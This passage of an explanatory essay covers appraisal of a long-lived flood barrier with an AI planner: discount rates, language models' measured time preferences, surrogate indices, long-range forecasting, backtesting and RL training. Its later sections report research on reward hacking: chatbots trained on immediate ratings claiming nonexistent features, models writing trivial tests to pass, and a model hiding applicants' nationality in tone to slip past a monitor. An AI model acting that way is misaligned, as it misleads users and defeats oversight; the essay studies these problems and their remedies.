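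Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics for the UK government followed this approach. It set δ at 0.1%, solely to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. With μ = 1 and growth of 1.3%, the discount rate was 1.4%, which gives the £1bn in year 80 a present value of £329m.

William Nordhaus objected that such a rate bears little relation to how people save and invest. His own climate model of the time used a δ of 1.5% and a μ of 2, which with growth of 2% gives a rate of 5.5% and a present value of £14m. He argued partly that the money could be invested elsewhere. At 5.5% above inflation, £121m would grow to about £8.8bn in 80 years, which the city's future residents might prefer to avoiding £1bn of damage.

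Future generations would get the invested money only if 16 officials in a row, each serving five years, resisted spending it. A barrier is much harder to divert to other uses. The argument from market returns is strongest where a protected fund already exists, as in Norway, and weakest where the realistic alternative to the barrier is spending the money this year.

Kenneth Arrow objected that giving future people equal weight demands too much of people alive now. In a simple model where output rises in proportion to capital, a society with δ = 0 should save a fraction 1/μ of its income. With the UK's recommended μ of 1.25, that is 80%. Few people think anyone owes the future so much, and Arrow concluded that morality permits some preference for oneself and one's own generation. Defenders of equal weight can reply that the model leaves out technical progress, which would make later people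 richer without such saving. They can also set an explicit cap on the present generation's sacrifice while still counting a child in 2106 as fully as a child today.

That reply works well for a single barrier. Paying its £2bn cost would take nowhere near 80% of anyone's income, so Arrow's worry gives little reason to discount its benefits. The worry becomes serious when one rule governs every public investment. Freeman and Groom found little good evidence on δ and kept it at 0.5%, partly on the basis of expert opinion. They left fairness to be considered using the table of undiscounted figures. How much say future people should have in setting the rate is a separate problem.

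The difference between ethical and market-based rates may also be smaller than it was in 2006. Both are now about 2% before adding a risk premium. Using the reviewers' market-based estimate of that premium, 1.9%, instead of the 1% they recommend would bring the total to 3.9%, which happens to be the rate at which the barrier breaks even.

### The rates that language models use by themselves

If nobody sets a discount rate, the planner may still act as if it had one. To measure such tendencies, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, asked 16 language models released between May 2024 and November 2025 to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers raised the later sum in small steps and asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time. They then calculated the yearly interest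 rate that best matched each model's choices.

The answers ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Model age does not explain all of the spread, since the recent Gemini 3 Pro Preview was at 11.3%. The barrier would roughly break even at the lowest rate, but at the highest its benefits would be worth about a third of its cost.

Most models were fairly consistent. In a separate check on six of them, adding one of 36 names for the user had no significant effect, and the choice of model explained 98% of the variation. But the longest delay tested was five years. A sensible choice between cash now and cash later also depends on the interest rate on savings, so the results may reflect interest rates more than the value of future people.

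A second experiment seems to show more patience. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a 27-question test that psychologists use on people, with delays of days to months. The test estimates a number, *k*, such that a sum arriving in *D* days counts as 1/(1 + *kD*) of its full amount, so a higher *k* means more impatience. People in the comparison group scored 0.013 and the models between 0.0016 and 0.0041, so the models discounted three to eight times less steeply. The low end of that range comes from a small Qwen model that the researchers had told to play a heroin user. With no such role, the range was five to eight.

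Even the lowest discount rate among these models, 58% a year, makes $100 in a year's time worth only $63 today, and nobody should apply that rate to costs and benefits in year 80.

The patience also disappeared when the researchers changed the method, raising the later reward until each of two small Qwen models switched to it. Average *k* was between 0.04 and 0.23, which means steeper discounting than in people. One model preferred $31 today to $620 in a week, and gave inflation as a reason in some of its answers. Another, in the role of a heroin user, chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had at once.

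Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, often with a deadline for the money to arrive. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The study's main model, a Qwen model with four billion parameters, still chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly by picking whichever option was listed first. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and a few other large models were right in 95% to 100% of cases.

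Some large models did worse when the question gave no deadline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year option 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% of the time when it was listed first. Claude Opus 4.7 chose it more than 90% of the time in either position. A flood authority could get opposite advice from Sonnet by changing the order of the two options in its request.

These tests involve small choices about money, which is a different task from planning a barrier. (The rates they measure are also different from the discount factor that developers set when they train a model by reinforcement learning.) Still, the results give no reason to trust whatever rate a model happens to use.

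Models do much better when someone tells them the rate. In *EconEvals*, Fish and colleagues gave 15 of the models a rate between 1% and 20% and offered them sums just above and just below the point where the choice should change. These models chose correctly 94% to 100% of the time.

### Setting the rate and checking that the planner used it

The overseer should fix the discount rate before the planner compares any options, because anyone who has seen the results can pick a rate that favours their preferred project. The written instruction should give the rate for each calendar year, the final year to count and the risk class. It should also say that all sums are in constant prices, because these rates exclude inflation.

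Growth needs special care because it affects both the discount rate and the forecast of damage. Freeman and Groom found that some UK departments used one growth figure for the rate and another for the benefits. If a planner assumed growth of 1.5% a year for the rate but 2% a year for property values, its estimate of flood damage in year 80 would be almost 50% too high.

Keeping the discounting out of the model is safest. The planner supplies undiscounted costs and benefits for each year, and a short program or spreadsheet applies the official rates. Anyone can repeat the calculation decades later, even if the model is no longer available.

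If the planner does the discounting itself, a sum with a known answer will expose most mistakes. Suppose the authority has adopted the review's standard schedule and asks for the present value of £1bn in year 80:

| Planner's answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| £121m | It applied the schedule correctly |
| £83m | It used the old UK schedule |
| £94m | It used 3% for all 80 years |
| £169m | It used 2.25% for all 80 years |
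| £19m | It used 3% throughout and also deducted inflation of 2% a year |

The planner may state the correct rate when asked but use a different one in its recommendations. The authority can test for this by adapting the method of Fish and colleagues. If a scheme's only benefit is to prevent £1bn of damage in year 80, the planner should recommend it at a cost of £115m and reject it at £127m. The authority should test several dates and wordings, present the options in both orders, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

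A planner can also favour the near term without changing the discount rate, by leaving out damage after year 30 or never proposing the more durable design. An engineer should therefore check the table of undiscounted figures for missing years and ask which designs the planner left off its shortlist.

The overseer should also ask for the break-even rate. Freeman and Groom oppose testing several discount rates in an appraisal because they want one official answer for each level of risk and length of time. A break-even rate need not undermine that if the decision is still based on the official rate. The barrier's break-even rate is 3.9%, close enough to the official rates that the next five-yearly review could change the result. If it were 12%, the overseer could spend time on the storm forecasts instead of arguing about discounting.

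## Judging a decision before its results exist

The discount rate determines what preventing £1bn of damage in year 80 is worth today, but not whether the barrier will prevent it. An official who has to sign now can look at early measurements, forecasts, the planner's record on past decisions and the opinions of other judges. Early measurements have the best evidence behind them, but the statistical method that uses them is poorly suited to a one-off project like the barrier.

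### Early indicators

An *early indicator* is something people can measure soon and use to predict a result they can't measure until much later. Statisticians call it a surrogate. Doctors use blood pressure to predict strokes, and a flood authority might predict how long a new embankment will last from how far it sinks in its first two years.

One indicator rarely captures everything that matters. In a paper first circulated in 2019, the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang therefore combined several into a *surrogate index*. Their method needs an experiment, in which some cases receive a new treatment and others do not, and a set of older cases whose long-term results are already known. From the older cases, an analyst works out the average long-term result *Y* for each combination of early indicators *s* and starting conditions *x*:

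index(*s*, *x*) = average of *Y* among older cases with the same *s* and *x*

The analyst then applies the index to the experiment:

long-term effect = average index of treated cases − average index of untreated cases

Suppose the authority builds 200 sections of embankment and randomly chooses half of them to get a new method of compacting the soil. In its old records, 10% of the sections that sank less than 5 cm in two years needed rebuilding within 30 years, compared with 40% of those that sank further. With the old method, half the sections sink less than 5 cm, so the predicted rebuilding rate is 25%. With the new method, 80% do, so the predicted rate is 16%. The authority can therefore estimate after two years, instead of waiting 30, that the new method will save nine in every 100 sections from rebuilding.

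*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind this estimate:

- *Unconfoundedness:* once the analyst has allowed for starting conditions, nothing that affects the results also influences which cases get the treatment. Random choice guarantees this.
- *Surrogacy:* for cases with the same early indicators and starting conditions, the treatment makes no further difference to the long-term result.
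- *Comparability:* early indicators predict the long-term result equally well in the old cases and the new ones.

Nobody can fully check the last two until the long-term results arrive. Athey and colleagues could check their method because they used an old experiment with nine years of employment records, a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to predict the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years. The estimate was also more precise than one based on the full records, with a standard error 35% smaller, because the index excludes later ups and downs unrelated to the training.

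The method has also worked in business. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used it to choose which newspaper subscribers should get a discount. After one month, the index's estimates of the discounts' effect were indistinguishable from estimates based on 18 months of actual revenue. But choosing subscribers by their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the newspaper's existing policy. Early revenue by itself is a poor guide because a discount reduces revenue immediately and pays off only if the subscriber stays. Companies still use such shortcuts. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes the "autosurrogate", which estimates the long-term effect on a measure as the early effect on the same measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor.

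These tests involved many similar people and results that arrived within nine years. The authority might have enough embankments and drains to use the index, but it has only one barrier. Few comparable barriers exist, none has completed a 100-year life, and rising seas would make the old ones a doubtful guide anyway. The authority can use early indicators to detect particular faults in the barrier, but not to estimate its lifetime benefit.

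### When the indicator improves and the result gets worse

Now suppose an AI planner designs the embankments, and its developer rewards it for keeping them from sinking in the first two years. The planner learns to add a stiff concrete facing, which keeps 95% of sections from sinking more than 5 cm. The index predicts that 11.5% of all sections will need rebuilding (0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 40%), less than half the old rate of 25%. But the facing traps water, which slowly weakens the soil, so 30% of the sections that sank no more than 5 cm need rebuilding. The true rate is 30.5% (0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 40%), higher than the old rate.

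Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. Here it arises because the facing shortens an embankment's life in a way unrelated to how far it sinks, which violates the surrogacy assumption. The old records accurately linked less sinking to longer life, because engineers used to prevent sinking by compacting the soil well, and well-compacted embankments last. A planner that searches only for the least sinking will also find designs that achieve it by other means, and the old records contain no evidence about those designs. Goodhart's law is the general form of this problem and says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

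A hidden common cause can also mislead the analyst. Firm ground makes an embankment sink less and last longer. If the records omit ground quality, the index counts benefits of firm ground as benefits of reduced sinking. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that this can happen even when the early indicators carry the treatment's whole effect. In its example, short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls. Adding indicators makes the index less likely to miss part of the treatment's effect, but does not remove a hidden common cause.

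The authority can protect itself by measuring some indicators that the planner never sees and isn't rewarded for. Measuring water pressure inside the embankment would have revealed the problem with the concrete facing within a few wet winters.

### Forecasts over 25 years

For a decision with no close precedents, the official has to rely more on forecasts. Few people have scored forecasts made decades ahead, partly because most old ones are too vague. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives some exceptions, such as a 1980 prediction that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.15 billion, 3% lower.

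The best evidence on political forecasts comes from questions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers after the 25 years had passed.

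The main measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Average Brier score (lower is better) | Nuclear status, 5 years | Nuclear status, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
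| Experts on the topic | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Always forecasting the actual frequency of change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Always forecasting no change | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

In their 25-year forecasts, the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't. They did better than forecasts set at the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Experts on borders, however, did no better than other forecasters. There was little reason beforehand to expect expertise to help with one topic and not the other, so credentials are weak evidence that someone can forecast how a flood barrier will perform.

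The nuclear result also rests on just three countries that changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues chose questions about slow change to give forecasters a fair chance, and they call the study exploratory. Sea level changes at least as slowly as nuclear status, but the number of people living behind the barrier in 2050 depends on politics and house prices. The official should therefore ask for separate forecasts of sea level and population, and trust the population forecast less.

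In the same data, averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years. Most forecasters who saw a substantial risk in the first five years raised their estimates too little for longer periods. If the yearly risk stays constant, a 10% chance over five years implies a 41% chance over 25 (1 − 0.9⁵). A planner that gives 10% and 20% for those periods should have to explain why the yearly risk would fall.

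The choice of score matters for rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a devastating storm a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and the storm comes. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.81, almost equally bad. Their logarithmic scores, −ln(*f*) for an event that happens after a forecast of *f*, are 4.6 and 2.3, a twofold difference. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring when the aim is to avoid missing catastrophes. The nuclear experts in their study had given nuclear war a lower chance than the others had, so a war would have ruined their scores.

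Discussion does not always bring experts closer to agreement about the distant future. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, specialists and *superforecasters* (generalists with excellent records of forecasting short-term questions) debated threats to humanity for four months. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 1%.

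The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later scored the questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The groups were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had estimated a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had estimated 8.6%. This happened in July 2025. Accuracy on the resolved questions had no clear relationship with people's forecasts of long-run risk, so the scores were not enough to decide whose forecasts about 2100 to believe.

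AI forecasters have no long-range record, because no current model has existed for ten years. ForecastBench, a public test that began in 2024, includes some forecasts up to ten years ahead, but the first ten-year forecasts will not come due until 2034. By then the models that made them will probably be out of service. An AI forecaster's short-term record is some evidence of skill, but the tournament is a reason not to rely on such records for forecasts a century ahead.

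### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check yet

Forecasters have little reason to work hard on a question that won't be answered until after they retire. In 2021 Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Tetlock proposed *reciprocal scoring*, which pays forecasters for predicting the answer of another skilled group. Suppose two panels estimate the chance that the barrier's foundations will need major repairs by 2090. The panels may not communicate, and each member earns the most by correctly predicting the other panel's median forecast. Careful members can usually do this best by studying the evidence, since they expect the other panel to weigh it carefully too. In an experiment on questions whose answers could be checked, people rewarded this way were about as accurate as people rewarded for being right.

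The weakness of this method is that it rewards panelists for matching the other panel, even when they believe something different. An engineer on one panel might notice a flaw in the soil survey and put the chance of repairs at 30%, but expect the other panel to say 10%. If the penalty is the squared difference between the two answers, the engineer expects a penalty of 0.04 for answering honestly and none for answering 10%. The authority can reduce this problem by circulating new evidence, but not forecasts, to both panels before they answer. The engineer can then report the flaw and expect the other panel to take it into account.

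Shared mistakes are harder to fix, because two panels that learned from the same textbook may agree on a wrong answer and still receive the full reward. If both panels consult the same AI model, their agreement is almost worthless as evidence, so at least one panel should work without the planner or any closely related model.

### Testing the planner on old decisions

*Backtesting* means running a decision-maker on old decisions whose outcomes are known. The authority could take every large flood scheme that a country approved between 1970 and 1995, rebuild each file as it stood on the day of approval, and ask the planner to choose an option and forecast its results. It should select schemes by a rule like this because a list drawn from memory would contain too many disasters.

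Even a complete list provides little evidence about rare storms. If the yearly chance of a severe storm is 2%, more than half of 30-year-old barriers have never faced one, so even barriers that are too low could count as successes because they haven't flooded yet. Construction cost, opening date, repair bills and the number of gate closures are better outcomes to compare. A backtest also shows only what happened under the option people chose, so it tests the planner's forecasts more directly than its choices.

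The harder problem is that the planner's training data may already include the outcomes. Venice began building its MOSE flood barrier in 2003 and first used it against a high tide in 2020, after long delays, large overspending and a corruption scandal. A model trained on recent text has all of this in its training data. Deleting the city's name from the file would hardly help, because few other projects involve 78 gates across the inlets of a lagoon, and those details would still identify it.

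The authority can measure part of this leakage. A commenter on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* suggests giving a model only a paper's title and authors and asking it to recall as much of the paper as it can. The baseline is how well a model trained before the paper existed can guess. For flood schemes, the authority would give the model each scheme's name and approval date and ask what happened next.

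Suppose the planner picks the better option in 32 of 40 old schemes, or 80%. The recall test shows that it can recall the outcomes of 20 of them, and it picked correctly in 19 of those. In the other 20 it picked correctly 13 times, or 65%. Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 13% of the time, so the 80% score is little evidence of skill.

A recall test can also miss more general knowledge. Even if a model's training data never mentioned a particular scheme, it may have included how fast the sea rose after 1990 or what happened to construction costs. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using unpublished results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this in a test called Bio-Probe. OpenAI collected 21 private experimental results from seven academics and asked models to estimate the probability that each experiment would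 support its hypothesis. A flood authority could use its unpublished maintenance records in the same way. It could also commission a model trained only on old text, but that would test a different model from the one making the recommendation.

The other solution is to compare the model's output with events that happened after its information ends. *IdeaTaste* (2026) cut off the research literature at 2025, had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely proposed the specific approaches that the researchers pursued. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated them below the human papers, with the largest gap on expected success. Researchers may not have pursued the best ideas, but experts also gave the lowest ratings to AI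 ideas that no human paper shared, which makes it less likely that the models had found good ideas that everyone else missed.

A poorly chosen measure can also undermine a backtest. *TastyBench* asked models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models did badly, but the paper suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good research.

### Asking another AI to judge the proposal

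A second AI system could independently evaluate the planner's proposal in minutes. The closest evidence on such evaluations comes from AI safety research, where people also choose between plans before anyone knows the results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models choose the same research proposals as experienced researchers.

Ten recruited researchers scored, from 1 to 5, 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the confident researcher 60% of the time. The other models ranged down to about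 41%, and none did clearly better than chance.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on this task. With so few pairs, a model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

The models made errors that would matter to a flood authority. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. An AI judge might similarly approve the barrier because it answers the brief to "keep the sea out", when it would be better to question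 the brief and move some homes uphill.

*TASTE* measures agreement with experts, and the experts could be wrong. Before any discussion or filtering, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. An engineer would spend months reviewing a £2bn barrier, but a commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The commenter argued that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion.

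The engineer could also test the barrier against simulated storms before giving a verdict. Showing an evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating is called *hindsight simulation*, and it matters more for training.

The researchers' disagreements suggest how to organise a human panel. In 17% of them, one person had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one person did not know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct such mistakes before approval. In another 23%, people had different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work. A panel should record these expectations as separate forecasts, because later evidence may show who was right. An AI judge can help by looking for misreadings and missing precedents, but *TASTE* gives no reason to let the judge's overall verdict decide the matter.

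### What the approval file should contain

The official can record what would show that the barrier was the wrong choice, even without being able to prove that it is the right one. If the authority approves the barrier in early 2027 and expects it to open in 2035, the approval file might contain the following forecasts, with all sums in 2027 prices.

| Forecast | Expected value | Date of check | Value that would show the choice was wrong |
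|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | £2bn | 2035 | More than £2.66bn |
| Damage from a severe storm if there were no barrier | £4bn | 2035 | Less than £3bn |
| Rise in local sea level since 2027 | 8 cm | 2042 | More than 15 cm |
| Failures in 200 test closures of the gates | 1 | 2045 | 5 or more |
| Surges high enough to require closing the gates | 30 | 2050 | Fewer than 18 or more than 45 |

The values in the last column should follow from the original case for the barrier. At the standard rates that Freeman and Groom recommended, the barrier's benefits are worth £2.66bn, so they would not cover a construction cost above that. To justify a cost of £2bn, the barrier must prevent an average of about £60m of damage a year. If the chance of a severe storm is 2% each year, such a storm would have to threaten about £3bn of damage. The limit for gate failures is based on probability, because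 gates that fail once in 200 closures have only about a 0.4% chance of failing five or more times in 200 tests. Engineers would set the sea-level limit from the height of the barrier.

The row on smaller surges is there because severe storms are too rare to be informative. The probability of fifteen years without a severe storm is 74% if the yearly chance is 2% and 86% if it is 1%, so a quiet period does little to show which rate is right. Smaller surges happen often enough to be counted, but they are useful as an early indicator only if the relationship between small and severe surges stays roughly the same.

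A bad value does not always require action. If the cost reaches £2.7bn when the barrier is nearly complete, finishing it may still be sensible, and the forecast is then mainly useful for improving the next decision. Other values, such as a rapid rise in sea level, can serve as *review triggers*, which are events chosen in advance that lead to a decision being reconsidered.

Each forecast should give a range and a probability as well as the expected value. It should also pass what Tetlock and colleagues call the clairvoyance test, which requires that someone who could see the future be able to answer the question without asking what it means. "The barrier will perform well" is too vague to pass. "The tide gauge at the harbour entrance will show an average sea level in 2042 at least 15 cm above its 2027 average" passes, provided the gauge is still there. As Open Philanthropy points out, agencies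 sometimes stop measuring things reliably before a long-range forecast comes due, so the file should name a second gauge and explain how to convert its readings.

The planner and the human panel should record their forecasts separately before either sees the other's. Otherwise their agreement may only mean that the panel copied the planner, and nobody will be able to compare their accuracy later. The file should name the exact model version, include its backtest results with the recalled cases listed separately, and keep any dissenting forecasts. Whoever inherits the file will also need forecasts for the options that the planner rejected. If the barrier ends up costing £2.5bn, they can judge that cost better with a 2027 estimate of what higher embankments would have cost and how much damage they would have prevented.

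## Training an AI when no long-term result can be fed back

The approval file helps an official judge one recommendation. Late results cause a separate problem in training, which shapes what the planner tends to recommend. Developers train many models by *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model tries something, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. But the result that matters most for the barrier is how it performs in a severe storm, perhaps in the 2080s, when nobody will still be training the planner, so the developer has to base the reward on something else.

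### The discount factor

In RL, a reward counts for less the more steps away it is. Each step multiplies it by the *discount factor*, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, and training pushes the model to maximise

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …

where *r*₀ is the reward now and *r*₁ the reward one step later. If every reward is 1, the sum is 1/(1 − γ). This is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps ahead that training takes into account.

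Suppose the planner makes one decision a month for a simulated city. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 months, a little over eight years. Flood damage avoided in year 40 is 480 steps away and counts for 0.8% as much as the same damage avoided today. With γ = 0.999, the horizon is 83 years and the damage in year 40 counts for 62%. These settings correspond to yearly discount rates, as used to appraise public projects, of about 13% and 1.2%. A developer who sets γ to 0.99 instead of 0.999 could therefore produce a planner that neglects flood defence.

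The horizon is a number of steps, and a step need not last a month. If a planner takes 300 steps in an afternoon to read files, run calculations and draft one recommendation, γ = 0.99 gives it a horizon of 100 steps, or a third of that afternoon.

Choosing γ = 1 would give late rewards their full weight, but somebody still has to supply those rewards while training is going on.

### Simulated decades

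A simulator can supply the missing long-term results, because it can run a century of tides and storms in far less time. However, an AI planner trained this way learns to do well in the simulator, even where the simulator is wrong. For example, suppose a flood barrier costs £2bn and the true chance of a severe storm is 2% each year. At a 3% discount rate, the barrier's benefits are worth £2.53bn. If the simulator sets the chance at 1%, the benefits come to only £1.26bn, and the planner learns to reject the barrier. Training on more simulated centuries makes it reject the barrier more reliably, because the simulator still uses the wrong chance.

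Random errors also do damage, because the planner searches for whatever scores best. Suppose it compares 100 equally good designs, and the simulator misjudges each one's value by a random error with a standard deviation of £100m. On average, the winning design will look about £250m better than it is. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) tested how readily language models find such flaws, using four training games that each contained a loophole, such as a poor proxy for success or a chance for the model to evaluate itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

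Training on several simulators built by different teams reduces the errors that the teams don't share, but it doesn't correct for a process that all of them left out, such as water collecting behind a concrete facing.

### Foresight feedback

Developers can also base the reward on people's judgments. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. When the answers are advice, these judgments are *foresight feedback*, because they depend on predictions of how the advice will turn out.

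As Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out, the advice can influence that prediction. Let *U*(*s*) be the value of outcome *s*, and *b*(*s*) the probability that the evaluator gives it after reading the advice. Let *p*(*s*) be its probability according to a source that the advice cannot influence. Then

foresight rating = sum of *b*(*s*) × *U*(*s*) over all outcomes

hindsight rating = sum of *p*(*s*) × *U*(*s*) over all outcomes

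Suppose a barrier has a 10% chance of failing in a severe storm, and the outcome is worth 1 if it holds and 0 if it fails. After an honest report, the official puts the chance of failure at 10%, so the foresight rating is 0.90. If the report leaves out some worrying gate trials, the official puts the chance at 2%, and the rating rises to 0.98. Training on foresight ratings therefore makes such omissions more common. The hindsight rating averages 0.90 for both reports because the barrier is the same.

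### Hindsight simulation

Liang and colleagues propose *hindsight simulation*, which shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. They tested it on chatbots that advised people about shopping, restaurants and online courses.

In each test the chatbot could see three options, each with a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution. The customer could not see the features and had to ask about them. A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, chose one option or none, and judged which of two chatbot conversations had been better. In one version it judged right after the conversation, and in the other it was first shown the outcome of the purchase, which it had also simulated. The researchers collected 11,000 such comparisons for each kind of advice and used them to train two smaller models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

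They also scored how well the customer had really done. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the customer's requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

Training on immediate verdicts raised customers' satisfaction but reduced their real benefit. With one common training algorithm, Llama 2's average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the customer's real score fell to −0.71. In one example, the chatbot said that two of the three televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, though none did. When the model was trained on verdicts given with hindsight, the average rating was lower, at 0.41, but the real score was 0.18, and the chatbot correctly said that no television met the requirement. The restaurant and course advisers showed the same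 pattern.

Training Llama 3 with hindsight feedback on only the shopping task also raised its average accuracy on a separate set of hallucination tests from 44% to 50%. After training with immediate feedback, it scored 43%.

Language models played all the customers in these experiments, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online. Each participant questioned one of two versions of Llama 3 about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

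| Result with human customers | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to keep or return the product | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people could barely tell the two chatbots apart. An official who approves a barrier and leaves five years later won't be there to give a second rating once the outcome is known.

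### When the simulated outcome is wrong

Hindsight simulation still needs a simulator, but Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's mistakes do less harm here. If the simulator never sees the chatbot's advice, its errors do not depend on how the chatbot words that advice, so training does not reward the chatbot for misleading advice. Their results support this. When Llama 2 simulated the outcomes itself, less accurately than the larger model, the customer's real score was 0.12 instead of 0.18, still far above −0.71.

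Showing evaluators simulated outcomes protects against misleading words more than against bad choices. If the simulator underestimates the chance of storms by half, evaluators will see a century in which the flood barrier was mostly a waste of money. The planner then learns to make the wrong recommendation and describe it honestly. In the shopping tests, whether a television had 8K resolution was a recorded fact, but no such record exists for a flood in 2085. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not capture complicated causes over long periods.

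They also calculate how much an evaluator can miss if the simulation stops early. After *N* steps of results, the estimated difference in value between two policies can be wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward per step − lowest reward per step) / (1 − γ)

With yearly steps and a discount factor of γ = 0.97, close to a discount rate of 3%, stopping the simulation after 30 years could miss up to 39% of the largest possible difference. Stopping after 100 years could miss less than 5%. The bound assumes that the simulated years are accurate, so extending an inaccurate simulation does not help.

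### Approval-based training

*Approval-based training* rewards the AI for steps that an overseer judges promising, without using any real or simulated results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a version at Google DeepMind called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval").

Ordinary RL trains a model in situation *s* to choose the action *a* that maximises

*r*(*s*, *a*) + expected discounted rewards from all later steps

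MONA removes the later rewards and adds the overseer's judgement:

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Removing the later rewards is the same as setting γ to 0, which gives an effective horizon of one step. The model can still learn to take actions that will have benefits in 2085, but only if the overseer can see why they would.

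This restriction is meant to stop the model from getting reward through a trick spread over several steps. Suppose the planner first writes the acceptance tests for a barrier, then designs the barrier, and is rewarded if the design passes. Ordinary RL teaches it to write easy tests, because they make the later reward easier to get. Under MONA, the planner's reward for the tests depends only on how good they look to the overseer, not on whether the design later passes them.

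Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary RL with MONA in three cases, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on their correctness but not on how thoroughly they checked the program. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. It earned more reward than the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

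In the second case, the model had to rewrite invented loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decide on each loan from the rewritten text. Cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it 100% of the time, so the model could gain by cheating. With ordinary RL, it learned to hide the nationality in its tone by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

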